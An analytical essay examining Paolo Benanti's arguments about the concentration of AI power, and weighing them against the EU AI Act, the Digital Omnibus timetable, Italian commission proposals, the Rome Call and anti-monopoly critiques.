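In his 12 April review, *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*, Maffettone traces the book's idea of control to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Michel Foucault had described societies that discipline people in particular places, such as factories and prisons. Deleuze thought control was leaving those places and becoming continuous. Benanti applies this to an economy in which software defines the product, so that someone who buys a car is really buying a licence to use it. With language models, power comes from controlling the processes that generate information, and no longer from deciding who may see it.

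Benanti's history in the book ends with what Maffettone calls the greatest concentration of power in human history. Gaggi reports that this claim rests on a comparison with IBM. Its mainframes controlled only the operations of companies and governments, whereas the platforms of the four or five companies that dominate AI reach into the daily lives of billions of people.

The comparison with IBM is fair, but the claim about all of history goes too far. Platforms reach more people than any government ever has, but Stalin's state could starve, imprison or shoot the people it reached, which no technology company can do to its users. The claim holds only if reach matters much more than what the powerful can do to each person, and neither review gives a reason to measure power that way. Maffettone is also not impartial, since he and Benanti write together.

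Benanti's other worry in the book is political. Maffettone says that Benanti sees large companies adopting an ideology somewhere between market libertarianism and the authoritarian right, with the investor Peter Thiel as one of its priests. Two months later, in their joint essay, Benanti and Maffettone dated the change to a meeting just after the 2016 US election. Trump had invited the heads of the big technology companies at Thiel's suggestion, and the carmakers who had once represented American industry were absent. Benanti and Maffettone argue that technology executives now want to steer politics directly, not just propose economic policies. The meeting is weak evidence for this, because it was Trump who summoned the executives. Thiel and his Palantir co-founder Alexander Karp have set out their plans for the West in books and essays, which are better evidence of the ambition but don't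 show that it has succeeded.

### His reading of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed his encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industrial labour that founded modern Catholic social teaching. In an interview with Decode39, *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, Benanti said the date was deliberate. He argued that Leo XIII wrote because industry had put the lives of millions under the control of people who answered to no one, rather than to criticise steam engines. "The issue was power, not technology," he said. He sees the same thing happening today with computational power, which a few transnational companies hold without adequate democratic accountability.

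Benanti then applied the principles of Catholic social teaching to AI. The "universal destination of goods", the principle that the earth's goods exist for everyone, means that a few private owners may not treat data and platforms as theirs alone. Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should stay as close as possible to the people they affect, requires democratic control over algorithms that shape a community's life. Human dignity makes automated surveillance a matter of freedom as well as privacy.

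This reading focuses on one theme in a broad document. The contents list of the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) includes "truth and democracy" and "the culture of power", but also unemployment, schools, addiction and weapons. Another Catholic ethicist, Kirchschlaeger (2026), also stresses control in *"AI" as a Challenge to Human Dignity*, and says that Leo calls for global regulation and independent oversight. But Benanti's contrast between power and technology is sharper than Leo's wording. The encyclical holds that technology takes on the characteristics of those who finance and design it. If so, technology built by the wrong people is itself part of the problem.

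The comparison with 1891 also has a limit that Benanti did not mention. *Rerum Novarum* condemned the greed of employers and asked for just wages and workers' associations, but it firmly defended private property. A reader who follows Leo XIII closely might therefore accept private ownership of the data centres and concentrate on what the owners owe to everyone else.

According to *La nuova logica del dominio*, a blog post that shares the book's title, Benanti wrote in the Wall Street Journal on 29 May that AI gives the Church a new mission to teach people what deserves to be believed. But the Church, too, is a transnational institution that voters do not control. A defender of Benanti could reply that nobody has to use the Church to find a job or see a doctor, at least in today's Italy, which again makes dependence the issue.

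### How few are the hands?

The evidence for concentration is good, though less exact than Benanti's language. Editori Laterza, advertising another of its books, lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Apple, Nvidia and Elon Musk's companies among the businesses worth more than a trillion dollars. But market value reflects investors' expectations, not computing capacity. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues measured capacity more directly in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In their data, companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and governments and universities held most of the rest. About three quarters of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. These figures fit well with Maffettone's remark that control sits in a few places in those two countries.

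The strongest public models are also in few hands. In December 2026 they came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The main objection is that open-weight models spread this power. Their developers publish the billions of numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Numerico (2025) recounts in *I tycoon sono allergici alle regole* that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model, R1, which rivalled OpenAI's reasoning models and led to a fall in some technology shares. Almost two years later, the best open-weight models are still Chinese and are some months behind the leaders, but for many uses that delay hardly matters. A newspaper can summarise council minutes with a model it runs itself, without fearing that a supplier will withdraw it.

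Open weights spread the use of models much more than the ability to make them. Training a leading model still takes an enormous number of chips. Users who can't afford the hardware to run a large open model rent it, often from the same cloud companies. If DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals stopped publishing their models, existing copies would keep working but would soon fall behind newer models.

Benanti answers this kind of objection in the Il Sole article, although he was writing about cryptocurrency. He argues that decentralising a technology can move power from one group of private actors to another, neither of which answers to the public. The same is true of open models. Once thousands of people have copies, no parliament can supervise every use, and the company that made the model can't withdraw it.

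The same answer applies to the objection that competition already restrains the leading companies. Three rivals have good reason to offer better models at lower prices, but much less reason to protect people who aren't their customers, such as voters who see a campaign's AI-written messages. Benanti did not make this argument in the interviews and articles discussed here, but it follows from his demand for democratic accountability.

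Both replies weaken his thesis. If power is dangerous both when three companies hold it and when thousands of developers do, then how many hold it matters less than his talk of oligarchy implies, and his argument has to depend mostly on accountability. Concentration has one advantage on this view, because a government can inspect three companies more easily than a million downloaded copies of a model.

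It also matters who would hold them to account. Benanti usually sets private companies against democratic institutions, and he told Welt am Sonntag that those institutions are completely overwhelmed. Other writers separate the two less clearly. In *Potere digitale*, Torchia (2026) treats digital power both as the power of platforms and as a new way for the state to exercise its own. The economist Dario Guarascio, in another Laterza book from 2026, describes states and large technology companies as dependent on each other, with governments protecting platforms abroad and using AI for surveillance and war. Calloni (2026), in an article on Thiel and "sophocracy", or rule by those with privileged access to computational knowledge, also describes economic and political control as converging. If these writers are right, giving governments more power could strengthen the alliance that Benanti wants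 to break up.

Thiel takes this suspicion of public power much further. Fortune (2026) describes his argument that the Antichrist would be a kindly administrator who speaks of safety and ethics and uses existential risk to justify sweeping global authority. Fortune notes that this figure closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel clearly has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't make the fear of an overpowerful regulator foolish. Benanti's remarks to Heuer suggest that such a regulator is a long way off. After serving on the UN advisory body, he said that experts can draft ideal rules for the world, but every country keeps its autonomy, which "also involves the power of markets and money".

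## Guardrails, the EU AI Act and their limits

Benanti doubts that a world regulator is coming, but he wants governments to regulate AI. In January 2024 he told the Associated Press that regulation should keep AI compatible with "that fragile system that is democracy" but shouldn't limit the technology's development. He calls such rules guardrails because they limit how people may use a technology without stopping others from developing it.

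### Road rules and seat belts

Benanti explained guardrails by comparing AI with cars in *Intelligenza artificiale. L'AI Act dell'Unione europea è una cintura di sicurezza* (Benanti, 2024), an Avvenire article published on 15 March, two days after the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act. The Act sets duties according to the risk of an AI use or model. Benanti argued that countries wrote highway codes to stop cars from killing people, without meaning to destroy the car market. Crash barriers, driving licences and number plates left people free to go where they wanted at less risk. He calls the Act a seat belt in the title, and he later told Heuer that the belt protects human dignity, "the most fragile part of us", which the speed of innovation could damage.

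The comparison fits much of the Act. Road law mostly controls how people use a car, so the same car may do 130 kilometres an hour on an Italian motorway and 50 in town. Similarly, the Act lets people use face recognition software freely to sort their holiday photographs, but sets strict rules for police who use it on a crowd.

The history of the car is less helpful to Benanti, and makes his comparison a warning about what happens when rules arrive late. He told Heuer that "we start by drafting the rules for driving in public", but cars came before the rules. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, more than seventy years after Karl Benz patented his car, and Italy didn't make people in front seats wear belts until 1989.

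It is also harder to test whether a law protects dignity or trust than whether a seat belt saves lives. Engineers can crash a car with a dummy inside and compare deaths with and without belts. Nobody has an equivalent test for dignity or trust, so a weak rule could stay in force for years without anyone noticing. Deepfakes of candidates are also usually deliberate, unlike most car crashes. A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians from a driver who aims at them, so the police need to find the driver.

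### Slow law and fast technology

Benanti doesn't want legislators to hurry. He told Heuer that slowness "turned out to be an advantage" for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. He thinks this gave legislators time to define what they wanted to protect. They covered any data that can identify a person instead of listing particular kinds. In a 2024 talk, *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, Benanti said that nobody considered the way a person breathes to be personal data when the EU passed the GDPR, but that the law protects it now that it can identify someone.

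He is right about how the definition works, but it predates the work on the GDPR. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already covered "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and a Council of Europe convention had used almost the same words in 1981.

The AI Act would have been a better example. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no separate rules for models that can do many tasks. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and legislators added such rules before they reached a deal in December 2023. If they had finished in the summer of 2022, they would have missed the technology that Benanti now worries about most.

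In May 2026, however, Benanti warned Decode39 against delay. AI systems already affect access to work, information, justice and health care, he said, and each year without adequate governance makes imbalances of power harder to correct. In other words, more people and institutions come to depend on the companies while legislators deliberate. The two positions are compatible if legislators take their time deciding what to protect and then apply the law quickly. Benanti hasn't put it that way, but he did tell Heuer that regulation is "something temporary that needs to be adjusted".

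Adjusting a law can weaken it as well as update it. In July 2026 the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process. The Commission's first draft would have narrowed the definition of personal data, the feature of the GDPR that Benanti praises. Large companies can afford to lobby at every revision, so a law that legislators often reopen may suit them better than one that is hard to change.

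### Is the AI Act a human rights law?

Benanti supports the AI Act mainly because he sees it as a defence of human dignity. In the Avvenire article he called dignity the level below which life together must never fall again, and pointed to the twentieth-century totalitarian states that abandoned it. Some critics call dignity an empty formula that anyone can fill with their own philosophy. Benanti replied that classical philosophy, Christian ethics and European humanism all shaped the idea, so it doesn't depend on Christian belief. These varied origins explain why many people can accept dignity, but they don't explain what it forbids. Legislators who all believed in it still had to bargain over when police may use facial recognition.

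Benanti listed bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, social scoring, and remote facial recognition by police except to prevent serious crime. The ban on predictive policing covers only predictions that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person. Police may still use software that predicts where burglaries will happen.

Benanti told Heuer that the Act "isn't covering any industrial use of technology" and concentrates on human rights. The Act's text doesn't support this. In a 2024 press release, *Entrata in vigore della legge europea sull'intelligenza artificiale*, the Commission promised to protect fundamental rights but also described a single market for AI and an approach based on product safety. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules extend to employment,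 critical infrastructure, and AI inside products such as lifts and toys. They therefore cover a factory's use of AI to decide whom to hire, but generally not its use of AI to control the temperature of a furnace. L'Indipendente (2026) reported that amendments that year exempted industrial machinery, which brought the Act somewhat closer to Benanti's description.

His car comparison describes the law better than his talk of rights does. According to the European Commission, a provider must assess a high-risk AI system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and provide for human oversight before selling it. This resembles the safety approval of a new car. The AI Act mostly imposes duties on companies and has authorities check compliance, whereas the GDPR gives individuals many rights against whoever holds their data.

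### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act's timetable through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The long delays apply to the rules on high-risk systems. Most of the duties on deepfakes and chatbots kept their original date, and all of them now apply.

| Duty | Who has it | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model and publish a summary of its training content | Developers | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
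| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers of chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose that an image, sound or video is a deepfake | Those who use AI to make it | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers of generative AI | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| Assess and control high-risk uses | Mainly providers | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 inside regulated products) |

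The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the two dates for marking, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that this deferral doesn't apply to those who must disclose deepfakes. General-purpose models are those that can do many different tasks, including the models behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

If a campaign team uses AI to make a video of an opponent taking a bribe, the EU AI Act requires the campaign to tell viewers that the scene is artificial. The company that provides the video generator must build a hidden mark into the file. A platform whose software looks for the mark can catch the video even if the campaign says nothing. Feleppa (2026) reported in *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* that the fine for breaking these rules can reach 15 million euros. For a large company, the maximum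 under the Act is 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

A forger can still use a downloaded model that adds no mark. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Whoever made the picture of Francis in the puffer jacket would probably have had no duty to label it, although Midjourney would have had to mark it.

The delay matters more for persuasion. The Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, which would probably cover a chatbot that argues for a candidate. Until December 2027, the provider of such a chatbot mainly has to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and this disclosure did little to protect voters in the Harris and Trump experiment. France elects a president in spring 2027, before the stronger duties begin.

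Lobbying only partly explains the delay. In the European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Niestadt (2026) wrote that countries had been late in naming authorities and that technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. Companies would have had to obey rules without knowing exactly how. But L'Indipendente called the postponement an eternity given how fast AI develops, and this kind of slowness has none of the benefits Benanti claims for the GDPR, because legislators had already decided what to protect.

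On 2 August 2026, after the changes, Benanti called the Act a great "guardrail" for human dignity (Carcano, 2026, *Ai Act da oggi in vigore*). He was talking about the law's purpose, so the remark doesn't show whether he minds the delay. The article described that day as the Act's full implementation, but the high-risk rules were still sixteen months away.

The Omnibus also supports Benanti's case for revisable law, because it bans a type of app that few legislators were thinking about in 2021. Colombo's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the new bans, in force since 2 December 2026, include one on "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people.

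### What the Italian commission proposed

Benanti chaired the Italian Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione, which looked for ways to protect journalism and limit disinformation. Its report, *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, draws on hearings with publishers, journalists, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The hearings began in November 2023, before Benanti took over in January 2024, so he wasn't responsible for all of the commission's work.

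Benanti explained the problem to a parliamentary committee on 18 January 2024. According to the transcript, *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), he had three concerns: whether news organisations would still need journalists, whether publishers could afford to employ them, and how to treat technology companies that select and distribute news without a publisher's legal responsibilities. He conceded that stating the problems was easier than solving them.

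The commission's most demanding proposal was an Italian law requiring developers to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news content they had used. The AI Act requires only a summary of what a developer used for training. A newspaper can't simply search a model to find out whether a company used its articles, but it could check a register, as long as the developer filled it in honestly and Italian law could apply to a company that trains its models in California.

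The commission also wanted publishers to time-stamp their work, and it stamped its own report to show how. A program calculates a short code from the file, and a service signs the code together with the date. If somebody later changes even a comma, the file produces a different code, so readers can tell it isn't the original.

Benanti hoped such marks would make human work recognisable. He told the committee that users had learned to look for the padlock that browsers show beside a web address, and that journalism could have something similar. The precedent is awkward because Google had removed the padlock from Chrome a few months earlier. Many people thought it meant that a site was trustworthy, but fraudulent sites had it too. Similarly, a time stamp can show which newspaper published an article and when, which gives readers somebody to hold responsible, but it can't show that the article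 is true or that the journalist didn't copy it from a chatbot.

In the 2024 talk, Benanti called labelling human work and labelling machine output the two "guardrails" journalism needs. He was less hopeful about the second, telling the committee that marking the sheer volume of machine-made content was like asking a rock to hold back the sea, a line he took from an Italian song. For elections, the commission wanted the government to ask platforms for effective policies against manipulated text, audio and video. It also recommended a national AI authority or agency.

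Benanti said the government had left the commission full scientific freedom, and that turning its analysis into policy was a job for politicians. Alberto Barachini, the government undersecretary responsible for publishing, told Adnkronos in 2024 that the report had gone into the government's AI bill, which covered copyright, transparency and a new deepfake offence. The resulting law, in force since October 2025, allows up to five years in prison for harming someone by spreading a deceptive deepfake of them. According to GLACIS's *The EU AI Act in Italy*, it gave the main supervisory roles to two existing agencies rather than creating a new authority.

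### Enforcement across borders

Heuer asked Benanti whether AI needs a treaty like the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Benanti doubted that the nuclear treaty really works, but thought that "something is better than nothing". He called enforcement the real problem because there is no global police force. From his time on the UN advisory body, he concluded that "we have no solution".

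In the 2024 talk he applied the same doubt to the AI Act, since the largest AI companies are based outside the EU. Here he underestimates what the EU can do. The law firm Cooley explains that the Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company with millions of European customers has a lot to lose. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta, which is based in California, 1.2 billion euros under the GDPR. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, so less depends on each member state's willingness to act.

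This power works on companies that want to stay in Europe, but it does little about an anonymous forger in a country that won't cooperate. Benanti's pessimism about such cases is justified. He saw some hope in the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty, which he called a first trench in the defence of human rights. But the treaty binds only states that ratify it, and they must enforce it themselves.

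Governments can break the rules too. In July 2026 the EU warned Italy that using AI to monitor citizens breaks the AI Act (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*). Authorities may use live facial recognition only to look for missing people or victims of abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent terrorist attack, or to identify suspects in certain serious crimes. In this case the EU has to enforce the law against one of its own members, so distance and foreign ownership are not obstacles.

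### The Rome Call

Benanti has also tried to influence companies without using the law. He helped start the Rome Call, a non-binding statement of AI ethics principles that the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its principles include transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy. Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce signed later, as did Jewish and Muslim representatives.

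Benanti told Heuer that the Call isn't a set of binding rules and that "we are not giving anyone a stamp of approval". He wants it to start a movement in which signatories align their work with shared principles. Companies might require their engineers to take ethics classes, and religious schools would teach the same principles to tens of millions of pupils. The schooling may be the more realistic part of the plan, because religions run schools but have no power to inspect data centres.

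The obvious criticism is that a photograph of an executive signing beside an archbishop suggests to the public that the company is acting responsibly, while the signature obliges it to do nothing. Microsoft, which signed the Rome Call, is also one of the cloud companies whose power worries Benanti. In *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian philosopher Tafani (2025) argues more broadly that large technology companies steer universities towards AI ethics and unenforceable guidelines to divert attention from rights violations. She doesn't mention Benanti or the Rome Call, but the Call is an obvious candidate for her criticism because it is voluntary and two of the largest technology companies signed it at its launch.

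In Benanti's defence, he has never offered the Call as a replacement for law. The EU passed the AI Act four years after the Call's launch, so any companies that signed it hoping to avoid regulation in Europe did not succeed.

A better test is whether a signatory has ever given up something profitable because of the Rome Call. IBM is the most promising case. In June 2020, four months after signing, it announced that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. But its chief executive did so in a letter to the US Congress on racial justice, and he cited the company's principles, not the Call. Benanti could answer much of the criticism by publishing regular reports on what each signatory has changed and removing signatories that have changed nothing.

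### Guardrails or competition law?

The AI Act can require Google to label its chatbot without reducing the company's size. Rules on risky uses may therefore prevent many of the harms Benanti describes but leave his "oligarchy of the cloud" in place. They may even strengthen it, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers than a small one. The Omnibus tries to limit this effect by extending lighter duties to more mid-sized companies.

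Tafani starts from the concentration of power. She draws on the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, who argued in 1913 that choosing between regulating competition and regulating monopolies means choosing a form of government. Letting monopolies exist and asking them to behave well amounts to accepting an absolute ruler, even if that ruler turns out to be kind. John Sherman, the senator behind the first US antitrust law, argued in 1890 that people who won't tolerate a king in politics shouldn't tolerate one over the production and sale of necessities.

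According to Tafani, from the 1970s to the mid-2010s American courts no longer asked how much power a company had, only whether it had used that power in particular harmful ways, such as raising prices. By that standard, a free chatbot looks harmless. She concludes that the only democratic approach to AI is an anti-monopoly one.

Her diagnosis is close to Benanti's, and both use the example of a phone whose software the buyer only licenses. Benanti also said in the 2024 talk that monopoly is always the enemy of the common good. His example was Elon Musk's Starlink, which by his figures owned about 6,000 of the 18,000 objects in orbit. He argued that calling AI a common good achieves nothing unless people can access it without going through a monopoly.

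But Benanti didn't say what a competition authority should do about this. He emphasized chips more. He saw American control of them as the real bottleneck and wanted Europe to invest in alternatives. On competition, the Italian commission recommended little more than monitoring, with particular attention to advertising revenue.

Competition authorities could go further by stopping a cloud company from buying a promising AI developer, or by making it sell one it already owns. They could also require cloud companies to let customers move their data and software to a rival quickly and cheaply. This last measure may be the most useful for Benanti, whose complaint is about dependence. A hospital that can change supplier in a month has much less to fear from a new contract or a withdrawn model, even if the supplier stays as large.

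Tafani's "only" is harder to accept. Ten companies selling facial recognition could do more damage than one, and a forger can misuse a video generator no matter how many firms make them. Antitrust cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, but in September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. By Benanti's reckoning, power became harder to correct during those five years.
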